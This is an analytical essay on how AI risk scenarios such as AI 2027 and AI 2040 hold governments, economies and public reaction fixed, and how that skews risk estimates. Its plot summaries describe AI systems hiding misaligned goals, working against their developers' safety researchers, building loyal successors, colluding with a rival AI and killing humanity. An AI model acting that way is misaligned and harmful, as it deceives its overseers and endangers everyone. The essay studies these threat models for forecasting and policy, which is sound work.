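# Which parts of the world AI risk scenarios hold fixed

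## What it means for a scenario to hold part of the world fixed

Scenarios about the risks of artificial intelligence (AI) describe, step by step, how AI systems could transform society or escape human control. Forecasters, think tanks and government offices write them to predict, to warn or to argue for a policy. One of the most widely read, *AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues, 2025), follows a fictional American AI company, OpenBrain, month by month. By February 2027, OpenBrain's newest model can triple the pace of the company's research, and OpenBrain briefs the White House because the executive branch is "basically the only actor" that could still stop it. In a margin note, the authors explain that Congress and the courts are too slow, too divided or too deferential to the President, and too badly informed to do so.

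In 2027, AI 2027's Congress and courts behave much as they did in 2025, although the AI has changed a great deal. They are a fixed background, meaning a part of the world that the scenario leaves as it was at the time of writing, even though the events it describes would probably change that part. A reader who thinks frightened legislators would act faster to restrain OpenBrain will expect it to get less far and put the danger lower, while a reader who thinks they would act faster to help OpenBrain win a race will put the danger higher.

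### Terms

A scenario is a step-by-step account of one way the future could go, whether its authors offer it as a forecast, a warning or a recommendation. A threat model is narrower. It describes how a particular harm comes about, including who or what causes it, by which steps, and what would stop it. In the threat model inside *AI 2027*, training that rewards success at tasks more reliably than honesty gives an AI system goals its makers did not intend, and the system hides this and builds successors loyal to itself. A scenario built on this threat model also needs details that the threat model can leave out, such as a President, an election and a labour market, because its writers have to set the events at particular dates and decide what everyone else is doing meanwhile.

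Takeover means AI systems gaining control over humanity's future against human wishes. Takeoff is the period in which AI goes from roughly human-level ability to far beyond it, ending in superintelligence. *AI 2027*'s lead author, Daniel Kokotajlo, defined superintelligence on the Lawfare podcast in August 2026 as AI that is better than the best humans at everything while also being faster and cheaper. 80,000 Hours' *AI 2027’s author returns with a plan to change the ending*, an interview page from the same summer, instead uses "takeoff" to mean the full automation of AI research, which would come near the start of the period. A transition scenario describes how society as a whole changes as AI takes over more work and decisions, and it need not include a takeover.

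### The main scenarios

Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, and four co-authors published *AI 2027* in April 2025. Their stated goal was predictive accuracy. They started from the present day and wrote one period at a time, the first running to mid-2025, asking "what would happen next" until they reached an ending. They scrapped the draft and started over many times. They drew on about 25 tabletop exercises, a kind of wargame, and on feedback from over 100 people, including dozens of experts in AI governance and dozens in technical work. A scenario written this way begins with everything as it is in the present, and each part stays fixed until somebody asks how it would react. *AI 2027* contains many figures on chips, research speed and security levels, but much less about legislatures and courts.

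In the plot, OpenBrain uses each model to speed up research on the next. China steals the weights of one model (the numbers that make up a trained model), and the leading Chinese company, DeepCent, stays a few months behind OpenBrain. By September 2027, 300,000 copies of Agent-4 make a year's worth of algorithmic progress every week, and OpenBrain's safety researchers find signs that Agent-4 is working against them. A whistleblower leaks their memo, the public turns against OpenBrain, and a joint committee of executives and officials must decide whether to keep using Agent-4.

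The story splits into two endings at the committee's vote. In the race ending, the committee votes 6–4 to continue. Agent-4 designs a successor loyal to itself, most senior officials come to rely on that successor for advice, and the American and Chinese AIs strike their own bargain behind a public peace deal. In mid-2030, the system that results from the bargain kills almost everyone with biological weapons. In the slowdown ending, the committee votes 6–4 the other way. OpenBrain brings in outside researchers, shuts Agent-4 down and builds systems whose reasoning people can read. A tiny circle of people controls the AIs, and by about 2030 countries are joining a world government under obvious American control. Kokotajlo and his co-authors wrote the race ending as what seemed most plausible to them and the slowdown ending as the most likely route from the same point to human control. They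 recommend neither. They also did not claim to know when human-level general AI would arrive. In a November 2025 clarification, Kokotajlo and colleagues say that 2027 was their single most likely year at publication, and that their median estimates were somewhat later.

The sequel, *AI 2040: Plan A*, came out in July 2026. Thomas Larsen led the work at the AI Futures Project, which Kokotajlo directs. It describes what the team thinks should happen in a world where superintelligence would arrive in 2030 without intervention. Scott Alexander, who co-wrote the first scenario and wrote parts of this one, sets out the plot in Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A*. In the late 2020s the US government concludes that it cannot control events while the race with China lasts, and proposes a joint regime. Both countries take control of the supply of new AI chips, trace the existing ones, and move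 them into data centres that each side's inspectors can audit. They then raise a shared limit on AI ability together, and pause in the mid-2030s at about the level of top human geniuses. Those AIs spend the following years working on how to make more powerful ones trustworthy, and superintelligence follows in 2040.

Other publications serve planners more than forecasters or advocates. The UK Government Office for Science wrote *AI Scenarios 2030* (2026) to help policymakers prepare for several futures at once. In gradual scenarios, including accounts of gradual disempowerment, people lose influence as they hand work and decisions to AI, without a decisive battle or vote.

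### Four ways of holding something fixed

Authors can declare the assumption. Kokotajlo and his co-authors do this in the note on Congress and the courts, where they state the assumption and give reasons for it, so a reader who disagrees knows exactly where the disagreement lies.

Scenario writers can make the whole scenario conditional on the part they hold fixed, so that the story answers the question "if this, then what?" *AI 2040* stipulates that the United States makes only good choices, while every other country behaves as it naturally would, including by trying to thwart America. This stretches the word "fixed", because American policy does not stay as it was in 2026, but the scenario sets that policy in advance and no event in the story can divert it. A more ordinary case is a scenario in *Advanced AI possible futures*, a set from the think tank Centre for Future Generations (CFG),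 that starts from the premise that private funding for huge new training facilities dries up.

A scenario can hold part of the world fixed by not mentioning it. The race ending of *AI 2027* runs through November 2028 without mentioning the presidential election due that month, although the slowdown ending covers the same election over several chapters. This is a silent assumption, which the scenario neither states nor defends. A commenter on the announcement of *AI 2040* thought he had found another silent assumption, that politicians will treat AI and rivalry with China as a single issue by 2028, when most of them see the two as separate.

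A scenario can also hold part of the world fixed while changing a detail that affects nothing later. In *AI 2040*, Congress passes an AI Transparency Act in 2027, but Kokotajlo told Lawfare that it "doesn't really change the situation". In *AI 2027*, people gradually let AI agents make small purchases without asking first, and this has no effect on the plot. Fixed backgrounds like these are easy to miss because the scenario does describe a change.

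### Why every scenario does it

Scenarios hold part of the world fixed partly because the number of possible stories grows too quickly to write them all. Suppose a writer follows only five parts of the world and allows each of them three possible responses to events. That gives 3⁵, or 243, combinations for a single period and 243², or 59,049, for two. *AI 2027* has fifteen dated chapters before its endings diverge. No team could write every story over that many periods, and a text that tried to stay consistent with all of them would be too vague to check. *AI 2027* states that it aims to be as concrete and quantitative as possible, even though this means depicting only one of many possible futures.

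A scenario may also hold part of the world fixed because AI changes faster than that part can respond. Kokotajlo said on Lawfare that AI becomes so important in the first scenario that "everything else just sort of gets steamrolled by it". His claim is about adjustment time, which is how long a part of the world takes to respond to a change in AI. If Agent-4 makes a year of progress every week, a legislature that needed only six months to pass a law would be responding to a system 26 years of research out of date. That figure is theoretical, since the authors expect the method to reach its limits sooner. Holding Congress fixed over such a short period is a defensible approximation.

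This defence depends on AI progress being fast, and the speed is uncertain. Kokotajlo and colleagues think the progress they assign to the year 2027 could plausibly run up to about five times slower or faster. At a fifth of the pace, it would last until the end of 2031, which would include a presidential election and a midterm election and leave time for court cases to reach a verdict. *AI 2040* cannot use this defence, because its governments deliberately slow AI down for a decade, which gives every institution time to react. It therefore has to stipulate or predict what those institutions do.

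Readers also impose a limit, because they need a world they can recognise. *Plan A by AI 2040*, a review on the forum LessWrong, largely endorses the plan's advice but expects its narrative, like most science fiction, to depict a world more relatable and easier to understand than the one that will arrive.

### Load-bearing assumptions

Every scenario holds some background fixed, so a fixed assumption is not in itself a flaw. An assumption matters if the scenario's outcome or the action it recommends would change were the assumption false. One can test this by changing the assumption, keeping the rest, and working through the story again. The day after the AI Futures Project released its second scenario, a team member invited others, in *Additional research for Plan A*, to write new scenarios that vary anything in the published list of assumptions.

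Some assumptions that look important to a scenario don't affect its ending. In the race ending of AI 2027, the successor system Agent-5 is far better at persuasion than any human, and a sceptic might object to that assumption. AI 2027 says the story would make sense as written if Agent-5 were only as good at politics and lobbying as a typical corporate lobbyist. Officials already wanted to believe that the system was safe, and they feared China. If that is right, the ending doesn't depend on superhuman persuasion.

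Two of the committee's ten members vote differently in the two endings, so anything that could change two votes could change the outcome. AI 2027 attributes the switch in the slowdown ending to immense public pressure and the members' own fear that the system was misaligned. The main argument against slowing down is that DeepCent is just two months behind. The outcome therefore depends on both public reaction and the distance to the nearest rival. In the race ending, a somewhat angrier public or a somewhat slower competitor might have been enough to save everyone.

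An assumption can have little effect on a scenario's outcome on one timetable and a large effect on another. For example, AI 2027 leaves out the 2028 election. It describes December 2027 as probably the last month in which humans had any plausible chance of keeping control, so in the race ending as written, the election would come eleven months too late and the omission matters little. If the same events took a year longer, the election would come before that point, with AI already unpopular and a new President possible.

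When a scenario is a recommendation, the test applies to its advice. Kokotajlo told Lawfare that he may regret how *AI 2040* treats American law, where nothing important happens until the deal with China. He now thinks that serious domestic regulation would more realistically come first and would make the deal easier to reach. If he is right, keeping Congress nearly idle in the scenario's first years affected the advice. The goal stays the same, but a reader who wanted to bring the plan about should start with domestic law instead of waiting for China.

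Five backgrounds matter most in the published scenarios. The first is government, meaning what legislatures, courts and executives do once they see what is happening, and how fast they do it. The second is rivals and defenders, including competing developers at home and abroad and everyone who uses AI to protect the systems an attacker would target. The third is the economy, including jobs, wages and growth. The fourth is the law of persons, property and contract, which determines what an AI system may own or sign and who is responsible for it. The fifth is human thought and reaction, meaning how well people judge and keep up their skills when they have an AI adviser, how easily that adviser can sway them, and at what point they object.

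## What published scenarios state about the world around AI

*AI 2027* explains in a margin note why the authors expected so little from Congress and the courts. Such notes seem rare in academic papers. In *AI going rogue?*, Bareis, Ackerl and Heil (2026) examined 81 peer-reviewed papers on existential risk from AI, the risk that AI wipes out humanity or permanently ruins its prospects. They report that almost none of the papers properly considers the material, institutional or economic conditions under which AI would develop. Other authors do list their assumptions, and the lists differ a good deal in how much of society they cover.

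### A review of 81 papers

On 27 September 2024 the team searched Scopus and Web of Science, two databases of academic publications. The search terms paired AI with phrases such as "existential risk", "catastrophic risk" and "human extinction", and also covered "rogue AI" and uncontrolled AI. The team found 159 records in Scopus and 74 in Web of Science. Removing duplicates left 188, and screening the abstracts left 110. While reading these papers, the team dropped another 29 that were not in English or not mainly about existential risk and AI's part in it, leaving 81. At least two of the three reviewers read each paper, using a shared coding sheet.

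Bareis and colleagues asked which background and societal conditions the papers they reviewed discuss when describing the path to an out-of-control AI, such as the political climate, investment, and access to chips, training data and server farms. They found that most papers present AI as a stand-alone agent whose abilities simply keep rising. They also listed conditions that no paper used as a starting point, including conflict over chip supply, financial bubbles, inflation, right-wing populism and the concentration of AI infrastructure.

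They name a few exceptions. The philosopher David Thorstad argues that growth in AI ability will run into resource limits and the laws of physics. For example, transistors become harder to make as they shrink, and each further advance takes more research effort. Leggett compares an out-of-control AI to the corporate economy, which he describes as a machine that already manipulates individuals better than any person could, solely to earn a return on capital. Singler examines how stories about an AI apocalypse affect the way people see themselves now.

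Bareis and colleagues looked mainly for the conditions that AI development depends on, and less for how the world would respond to AI. A paper could meet their criterion by discussing chip supply at length while keeping every government as it was in 2024. But any paper in which society responds to AI has to mention society, so the share of such papers can be no higher than the share that discuss social conditions at all, and it is probably lower.

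### How far the finding reaches

The review leaves out the reports, books and forum posts in which the most detailed scenarios appear. It cites an earlier literature review which found that publications without peer review dominate the debate, but it covers only indexed journals, on the expectation that the arguments there had survived stricter scrutiny. The search was also done six months before *AI 2027* was published, and well before the UK government's scenarios for 2030 and *AI 2040*, which has a published list of assumptions. A dated scenario also has more need to describe institutions such as Congress than a philosophical paper on whether a misaligned AI would seek power. The finding of "almost none" therefore applies to journal papers and can't be assumed to hold for scenarios.

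The selection criteria may explain part of the result. An economist's paper on automation and wages, or a political scientist's on arms races, would qualify only if existential risk were its main subject. Such papers are the most likely to discuss the labour market or the behaviour of states. Some of the omissions may come from the way academic disciplines divide up the work. Bareis and colleagues also suspect that the more critical authors publish in places their search did not cover.

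The reviewers also give no count for each condition, so a reader cannot tell whether two or ten papers discussed investment. Which papers count as exceptions depends heavily on how much discussion the reviewers required. Elsewhere they describe Turchin's view that the chance of a conceptual breakthrough depends heavily on how many researchers work on AI, which ties it to funding. They also cite Hanson and Yudkowsky for the view that progress does not depend mainly on the availability of hardware. Both claims concern an economic or material condition, yet neither work is listed among the exceptions.

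Bareis and colleagues are openly critical of the field. They describe as "quasi-messianic" some authors' faith in a coming singularity, the point at which self-improving AI runs away from human control. They conclude that the futures in these papers are closer to "wishful worries" than to plausible paths that policymakers should prioritise. Two people read each paper, which protects against slips but much less against a leaning that the whole team shares. They published the list of papers, so a team with different sympathies could code them again.

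Until somebody does a count, the best check is a similar complaint from an author who takes catastrophic risk seriously. Chin (2025) maps the steps from hazard to harm for six such risks in *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks*, because he finds that existing accounts rarely show how today's systems would lead to catastrophe. He adds that writers discuss first-order effects more than second-order ones. His example is mass unemployment from automation, where writers neglect the political instability that follows. A scenario that stops at the unemployment has held politics fixed. Chin offers no count either. Together, the two sources make it believable that journal papers on existential risk seldom describe the world around AI, though how seldom remains unclear.

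### Google DeepMind's five assumptions

In April 2025 Google DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory, published *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (Shah, Irpan and colleagues, 2025), which sets out how it intends to prevent severe harm from artificial general intelligence (AGI). For illustration, the paper describes an AI system that matches or exceeds the top one per cent of skilled adults on a wide range of non-physical tasks. One chapter covers five assumptions about how AGI will develop. It summarises the evidence for each and explains what the assumption means for the plan.

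| Assumption | Content | Consequence for DeepMind's plan |
|---|---|---|
| The current paradigm continues | Developers keep making AI more capable mainly by scaling up computing power and data, and by using them more efficiently for learning and search | Work on safety methods that fit today's way of training AI |
| No human ceiling | AI abilities do not stop rising when they reach the level of the most capable people | Use AI systems to help supervise other AI systems |
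| Uncertain timelines | Nobody knows when highly capable AI will arrive, and 2030 or earlier is plausible | Prefer measures that developers can put in place at short notice |
| Improvement may accelerate | AI that automates research could speed up the development of better AI, which would speed up research again | Prepare to hand more of the safety work to AI |
| Approximate continuity | Abilities make no large sudden jumps as long as computing power and research effort grow gradually | Test the approach on each generation of AI, and leave more distant dangers for later |

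Shah and colleagues also test how much their approach depends on the first assumption by working out what would happen if it were wrong. If progress within the current paradigm stalled, much of their research would lose its relevance, but little harm would follow, because AI would remain too weak to cause the disasters they are trying to prevent. If a new paradigm replaced the current one, many of their plans would no longer fit, and they would have to rethink the approach from the beginning.

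All five assumptions concern AI, and none covers what governments will do, how rival companies will behave, how the public will react or anything else about society. Shah and colleagues put governance outside the paper's scope, though they call it "equally if not more important" than the technical side. They also set aside structural risks, meaning harms that arise from the interaction of many people, organisations and AI systems, and that changing any one of them would not have prevented.

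An earlier chapter does make one assumption about the industry that is not on the list. The plan for preventing misuse relies on dangerous abilities appearing first in frontier models from centralised developers. If such abilities came instead from combining many components, each easy to copy, safeguards on one component would achieve little, because an attacker could rebuild it without them. The paper also notes that if one developer adopts safeguards and another does not, an attacker can use the second developer's system. The misuse half of the plan therefore depends on how the rest of the industry behaves, which the five listed assumptions do not specify.

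The continuity assumption supports some confidence that AI developers can respond to problems, but very little that anyone else can. Shah and colleagues measure continuity against inputs such as computing power, and they explicitly decline to assume any limit on how fast AI improves in calendar time. However quickly new models arrive, a developer can test each one before building the next, but courts and legislatures work to a calendar. If ten generations of AI arrive in a year, the developer has had ten chances to notice a problem, while a parliament may have had one session.

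### An Oxford threat model with a stated world

*A polycrisis threat model for AI* (Bales, 2025) includes the state of society among its assumptions. Adam Bales, a philosopher at Oxford, explores the possibility that several harms from AI, such as disinformation, cyberattacks and unemployment, make one another worse until together they amount to a catastrophe. He notes that writers on future AI can handle uncertainty either by arguing that certain claims about the future are plausible or by assuming those claims and asking how great the risk would be if they were true. He chooses the second approach and calls the result a conditional threat model.

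Bales assumes, without argument, that the world around AI will resemble today's in three respects over the coming decades:

- **A multipolar, human-driven world.** Power stays spread among many people and human institutions, including governments and corporations. AI may concentrate it somewhat, but no single actor can ignore the united opposition of everyone else.
- **A human-comprehensible pace of change.** AI speeds up social and technological change, and some harm comes from people's failure to adapt. Change remains slow enough for people to engage with it, at least with the help of AI tools and more agile institutions.
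- **No unbounded and insatiable agentic AI.** AI agents become common, and some act flexibly in pursuit of a goal, such as an AI chief executive that tries to raise shareholder value. None resembles the hypothetical machine that conquers the world in order to make more paperclips.

He also expects AI to improve rapidly, equal or exceed people at many tasks, and become central to the economy, military affairs and research.

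These assumptions don't hold in *AI 2027*. Both of its endings contradict the first, and the speed of Agent-4's research contradicts the second. Because Bales states his assumptions, readers can see that the two aren't rival accounts of the same future. Someone convinced by *AI 2027* has no reason to reject the polycrisis model, and might even treat it as an account of the years before the takeoff. Bales allows for this in a footnote, where he says that his assumptions might hold only briefly and that getting through such a period well could still matter.

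Stated assumptions may still conflict with the events of the model. Bales wants readers to take the danger of extreme concentration of power seriously, but his first assumption, that the world is multipolar, rules out the most extreme form of it. A multipolar world can contain some concentration of power, but beyond some point the concentration would contradict the assumption, and the reader has to judge where that point lies.

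Bales also states that he concentrates on how things could go wrong. For example, he does not discuss whether AI might help those who defend computer systems more than those who attack them. He accepts that a full evaluation of his model would have to consider whether the benefits of AI prevent the harms. Until someone does that evaluation, the model supports his modest conclusion that a polycrisis is plausible enough to study, but gives no estimate of how likely one is.

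### An assumption about society inside an equation

Some assumptions about the world appear only as a mathematical condition. Ishizaki and Sugiyama, in *Will Modern AI Reach Singularity?*, a research poster from Japan's National Institute of Informatics, consider what would happen if a language model became good enough at programming to improve itself. They compare the spread of such models with that of ordinary malicious software, which they say follows a logistic curve. In its standard form the curve is

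dN/dt = rN(1 − N/K)

where N is the number of copies, r is the growth rate when copies are few, and K is the ceiling. Growth starts out nearly exponential and levels off as N approaches K. For malicious software, K reflects the outside world: how many vulnerable machines exist, how fast their owners patch them and how diligently people delete infected files.

Ishizaki and Sugiyama then add a term for the models' ability to improve themselves, and conclude that the number of models will grow faster than exponentially if dN/dt always stays above zero. This condition means that no outside disruption ever halts or reverses the spread. It could fail if engineers closed the security holes, companies switched off their servers or police seized them. This is a very strong assumption about how society behaves, and a reader could easily miss it in the inequality.

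The condition is also too weak to support the conclusion. Even an ordinary logistic curve satisfies it, because N keeps rising towards the ceiling without reaching it. With a ceiling of one million machines, growth per copy at 990,000 copies has fallen to a hundredth of r but is still above zero. For growth to be faster than exponential, growth per copy has to keep increasing. Self-improvement would have to keep raising r and also lift the ceiling fast enough that the limit never takes hold. Whether it could do so depends largely on what defenders do in the meantime, since they would be using improved AI too.

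*The Age of Superintelligence*, another paper by Ishizaki and Sugiyama, does discuss how social values would change. They expect a form of "broken communism" to emerge first, in which rights become separate from the capitalist system. But the discussion begins once superintelligence has safely arrived, so the social change comes too late to affect how AI developed.

### Gaps in the methods

Bareis and colleagues offer two explanations for the omissions they found. The first is that natural scientists dominate the field and draw little on the humanities and social sciences. The second is what they call strategic ignorance, in which authors leave out complications that would make the futures they describe harder to project. A review from RAND, an American research organisation, suggests a third, that authors lack the tools.

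*Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026) reports that no model with validated parameters links technical ability to social change. It separates three stages: an AI system with some ability exists, people use it widely, and its effects on productivity, jobs or security become measurable. Computer scientists usually forecast the first stage and economists the third, so one expert can predict AGI by 2030 and another no major effect on jobs until 2045, and both can be right. In American manufacturing, productivity gains across the sector came two to four decades after factories first adopted electricity. Sarma and colleagues do not assume that AI will take as long, since software spreads quickly and very capable AI might help with its own adoption. Without a validated model, a scenario writer who wants the economy to respond realistically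 has to guess the delay.

Sarma and colleagues also note that small teams build the influential forecasting models, that outsiders have not systematically tried to reproduce or break these models, and that the field has no common record of what each one assumes. They propose a resource that would set out the leading models' assumptions side by side, so that researchers could see which differences cause the forecasts to diverge. They also want critics to construct scenarios in which a given forecast fails.

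The RAND review states that it largely assumes investment and technical progress will continue on their current path, if at varying speeds. It lists tighter credit, public backlash and government regulation among the things that could end this, and says that a long stagnation would substantially alter the strategic picture, but it doesn't develop that alternative in detail. It therefore holds three possible responses from society fixed for most of the analysis, although readers at least know which ones.

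Sarma and colleagues say that their review is not a systematic one, and that language models wrote most of the prose from the researchers' outlines before the researchers checked the sources and revised the text. When they report that something is missing from the field, they are relying on their own knowledge of it, not on a documented search like that of Bareis and colleagues. They regard forecasting as useful and want to improve it, so their criticism is harder to attribute to hostility.

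### What declaring an assumption achieves

Bales states his assumptions, so a reader who doubts that change will happen at a pace humans can comprehend can set his model aside for that reason, without disputing what he writes about disinformation or unemployment. Readers can also vary one stated assumption and keep the rest, as the AI Futures Project invited them to do with *AI 2040*. DeepMind also gives evidence for each of its assumptions and explains what would follow if the first one failed.

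Stating an assumption does not make it likely. Suppose, for illustration, that the risk of catastrophe were 20 per cent in a world that met all three of Bales's conditions. That world would add 10 percentage points to the overall risk if it had a 50 per cent chance of coming about, but only 2 if it had a 10 per cent chance. The risk in other possible worlds would still be unknown, and a reader who quoted the 20 per cent without the conditions would be misusing it.

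A list of assumptions may be incomplete, since authors can state only the ones they have noticed. DeepMind's paper lists five assumptions, but its assumption about centralised development is not among them, and the summary at the front of the paper lists only four, leaving out the continuation of the current paradigm. Even when an assumption is stated clearly, a reader can't tell from the statement alone whether relaxing it would raise or lower the estimate of risk.

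## How a fixed background distorts an estimate of risk

Suppose a scenario's authors conclude that AI has a 20 per cent chance of causing a catastrophe if governments, markets and public attitudes stay as they are. To get from there to the overall risk, a reader also needs to know how likely the world is to stay as it is, and how dangerous AI would be if the world changed. The law of total probability combines these:

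P(C) = Σ P(b) · P(C|b)

Here C is the catastrophe, b is one possible background, P(b) is the chance that this background comes about, and P(C|b) is the chance of catastrophe if it does. The sign Σ means adding up over all possible backgrounds, which must not overlap and whose probabilities must sum to 1. A scenario that leaves the world as its authors found it, in a background b₀, can at best estimate P(C|b₀). Someone who treats that number as the overall risk makes an error of

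P(C|b₀) − P(C) = Σ P(b) · [P(C|b₀) − P(C|b)]

Each alternative background adds to the error in proportion to how likely it is and how much its risk differs from the risk under the fixed background. Holding the background fixed therefore causes no error if the background is certain not to change, or if changing it would not affect the risk.

### An invented example

In this invented example, two readers agree on the risk in each of two backgrounds but disagree about how likely each background is. In the hardened background, governments inspect AI companies, and banks and power grids secure their systems. In the weakened one, regulators lose staff and people stop checking the output of AI systems.

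| Background | Risk of catastrophe | First reader's weight | Contribution (points) | Second reader's weight | Contribution (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unchanged | 20% | 0.3 | 6.0 | 0.3 | 6.0 |
| Hardened | 8% | 0.4 | 3.2 | 0.6 | 4.8 |
| Weakened | 35% | 0.3 | 10.5 | 0.1 | 3.5 |
| Overall risk | | | 19.7% | | 14.3% |

For the first reader, the fixed estimate of 20 per cent is almost exactly right, but only because two errors nearly cancel. Ignoring the hardened background makes the estimate 4.8 percentage points too high, and ignoring the weakened one makes it 4.5 points too low. For the second reader, the errors don't cancel, and the fixed estimate is 5.7 points too high.

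Even the first reader could choose the wrong policy by holding the background fixed. Suppose a government can afford only one of two measures. An inspection scheme would cut the risk by 5 points, but only in the unchanged background, because a hardened world already has stricter checks and in a weakened world nobody would act on the findings. A programme to keep regulators staffed would halve the chance of weakening, from 0.3 to 0.15, and leave the background unchanged in those cases. An analyst who considers only the unchanged background would credit the inspection scheme with 5 points and the staffing programme with none, since regulators there never lose their staff. Across all three backgrounds, the inspection scheme removes 1.5 points (0.3 × 5) and the staffing programme removes 2.25 (0.15 × 15).

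Assuming an unchanged background doesn't make a risk estimate cautious, though the result can look like a cautious middle figure. *Review: AI 2027*, in the magazine Inference, quotes one of the scenario's authors calling it "a conservative position where the trends don't change". That may describe the events fairly, but a third reader who gave the weakened background a weight of 0.6 and the hardened one 0.1 would put the overall risk at 27.8 per cent, well above the fixed estimate.

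### Missing feedback

AI changes the world around it, and the changed world then speeds AI up, slows it down or makes it safer. A scenario that holds the world fixed leaves out this feedback. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that the chance of catastrophe is 2 per cent in each month of a dangerous year. The chance over the whole year is then 1 − 0.98¹², or 21.5 per cent. If alarming incidents in the first six months led companies and governments to halve the monthly risk for the rest of the year, the chance for the year would be 16.6 per cent. If the same incidents made rival governments race harder and doubled the monthly risk, it would be 30.7 per cent.

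The Inference review finds that *AI 2027* leaves out a feedback of this kind in the funding of AI research. In the scenario, AI companies use 80 to 87 per cent of their computing power for research and development in 2027, and the leading company's revenue reaches $120 billion in the second quarter. OpenAI expected to reach about that level in 2029. The reviewer argues that investors would not fund so much research without the sales to justify it. Lower sales would mean less computing power for experiments and slower progress, so AI would automate less work and sales would stay lower. The review also objects to the scenario's jubilant American officials, arguing that any threat to nuclear deterrence would alarm both governments and give them a reason to let each other verify what their AI can do.

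The funding loop is real, but it can also speed up research when high sales pay for it. The AI Futures Project's mid-2026 forecast update reports that the annualised revenue of the AI company Anthropic has grown tenfold a year for several years, though the team expects growth to slow. So far, the loop seems to have strengthened the trend that the reviewer expected it to weaken. A reader who notices that a feedback is missing can't tell from that alone which way the estimate of risk should move. An estimate that includes only the harmful feedbacks, as in some gradual scenarios, or ignores that defenders get better AI too, may be less accurate than one that includes no feedbacks.

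### Backgrounds that change together

Varying the fixed backgrounds one at a time and adding up the effects gives a wrong estimate of risk when AI drives several of them at once. Suppose three safeguards, such as a regulator, a free press and a company's own safety team, each have a 20 per cent chance of failing. If the failures were independent, the chance of all three failing together would be 0.2³, or 0.8 per cent.

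Now suppose that all three safeguards depend on the speed of AI progress. Progress has a 20 per cent chance of being very fast, in which case each safeguard has an 80 per cent chance of failing. Otherwise each has a 5 per cent chance of failing. Each safeguard still has a 20 per cent chance of failing overall (0.2 × 0.8 + 0.8 × 0.05), so someone who studied them separately would notice no difference. But the chance that all three fail is now about 10 per cent, nearly thirteen times as high as before.

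The chance that all three hold also rises, from 51 to 69 per cent. The effect on risk therefore depends on how many safeguards must fail for the catastrophe to happen. If all three must fail, the common cause makes the catastrophe nearly thirteen times as likely. If one failure is enough, the common cause lowers the probability of catastrophe from 49 to 31 per cent. In Bales's polycrisis threat model, several harms make one another worse, and most of the damage comes from this dependence.

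Protective responses can also occur together. In *AI 2027*, one leaked memo in October 2027 sets off a backlash among a public that already disliked OpenBrain, brings subpoenas from Congress, and leads European governments to demand a pause. The White House tightens its control for three reasons at once: fear of misalignment, fear of a company with too much power, and ordinary worries such as job losses. A reader who tested each reason separately might find that none was enough to make the government act.

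### Outside shocks

Wars, financial crises and scandals can change the background even when AI has nothing to do with them. In April 2025, Max Harms reviewed the AI 2027 scenario in *Thoughts on AI 2027*. Harms is a researcher at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which has long warned of extinction from superintelligence. He agrees with most of the scenario but calls it "unrealistically smooth". He lists events that could interrupt it, including tariffs on AI chips, a major terrorist attack, a war between a superpower and its neighbour, the exposure of an important chief executive as a criminal, and drastic regulation by Congress.

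Harms blames the team's method of repeatedly asking what would most plausibly happen next. He compares this to the planning fallacy, in which people underestimate how long a project will take because their plan contains no mishaps. Eli Lifland, a co-author of the scenario, describes the same problem in AXRP's *Eli Lifland on AI 2027* (2026), a podcast interview recorded before *AI 2040* came out. If some very strange event has a 3 per cent chance of happening each month, a writer who always picks the most likely outcome will leave it out every month. Lifland thinks that the team should probably have included more such events, but that critics would then have seized on whichever one it chose.

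*AI 2027* covers the 32 months between its publication and December 2027. If such an event has a 3 per cent chance of happening each month, the chance of none in that period is 0.97³², or about 38 per cent, so at least one is more likely than not. The version with no event is still the most likely single story, since a version with exactly one event, in a month chosen in advance, has a probability of only about 1.2 per cent. An author can therefore choose the most probable story and still leave out something that will probably happen.

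Harms also argues that shocks delay AI more than they speed it up. If superintelligence is two years away, a hardware breakthrough can bring it forward by two years at most, whereas a war or a strict law could delay it by ten. He therefore puts the median date for losing control around 2030 or 2031, although he considers the end of 2027 the most likely date in any single scenario. The AI Futures Project found in its mid-2026 update that progress had run at roughly 70 to 90 per cent of the pace in *AI 2027*. The slower pace fits Harms's prediction but doesn't show that shocks were the reason. Part of the gap arose because the team had overestimated how much AI was already speeding up research when the scenario came out.

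A later date probably means less danger, since people have more time to prepare. Harms thinks the outlook is much better if superintelligence comes after 2030, and he says Kokotajlo shares this view. But a shock that delays AI can also damage the safeguards. A war over Taiwan would cut off the supply of chips and end most hope of cooperation between America and China. Harms expects the real world to have worse information security, fiercer competition and less concern for safety than *AI 2027* does, and he concludes that none of his disagreements changes the big picture. His criticism therefore supports later dates more than it supports a lower estimate of the danger.

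### Wrong attribution of the cause

When AI is the only thing that changes in a scenario, it appears to cause everything that follows. In the invented example, the same AI carries a 20 per cent risk in the unchanged world and an 8 per cent risk in the hardened one. The 12-point difference depends on both the AI and the institutions that failed to respond to it, and better training methods or better institutions might remove it. An analyst who sees only the unchanged world will tend to look for ways to fix the AI.

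The same confusion can affect how people judge a forecast afterwards. The AI Futures Project has admitted that it had not made clear whether its dates were forecasts of when AI systems would actually reach certain abilities or of when they would do so if no government slowed them down. Its supplementary material implied that the forecasts allowed for such slowdowns, but the team had not thought much about this, and some members assumed they did not. If a forecast date had passed without the expected AI, nobody could have said whether the technical model was wrong or a government had slowed development.

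The project now makes its forecasts conditional on AI developing as fast as is technically feasible, which it considers more informative than allowing for various degrees of slowdown. This makes the technical claim easier to check, but a reader who wants to know when the AI will actually arrive also needs an estimate of government action. If progress slows soon after a new law takes effect, someone will still have to work out whether the law or a technical limit caused the slowdown.

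### When little has time to change

Kokotajlo gives the best defence of a fixed background, which is that AI may change too fast for the background to respond. If so, the probability of b₀ is close to 1 and the error in the formula is close to zero. One can check this by dividing the length of the takeoff by the time the background takes to adjust. If the result is far below 1, the takeoff will end before the background has time to respond.

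The European Union's AI Act gives a rough adjustment time for legislation. About 5.3 years passed between the European Commission's proposal in April 2021 and August 2026, when the Commission gained the power to enforce the Act's rules on general-purpose models. For a one-year takeoff, the ratio of takeoff time to adjustment time is 1 ÷ 5.3, or 0.19, so a legislature that started work when the takeoff began would be less than a fifth of the way through when it ended. For a ten-year takeoff the ratio is 1.9, so there is enough time to write and begin enforcing one such law and get most of the way through a second. In *AI 2027*, the period from an AI that can do all of a company's coding to superintelligence lasts nine months, which gives a ratio of 0.14.

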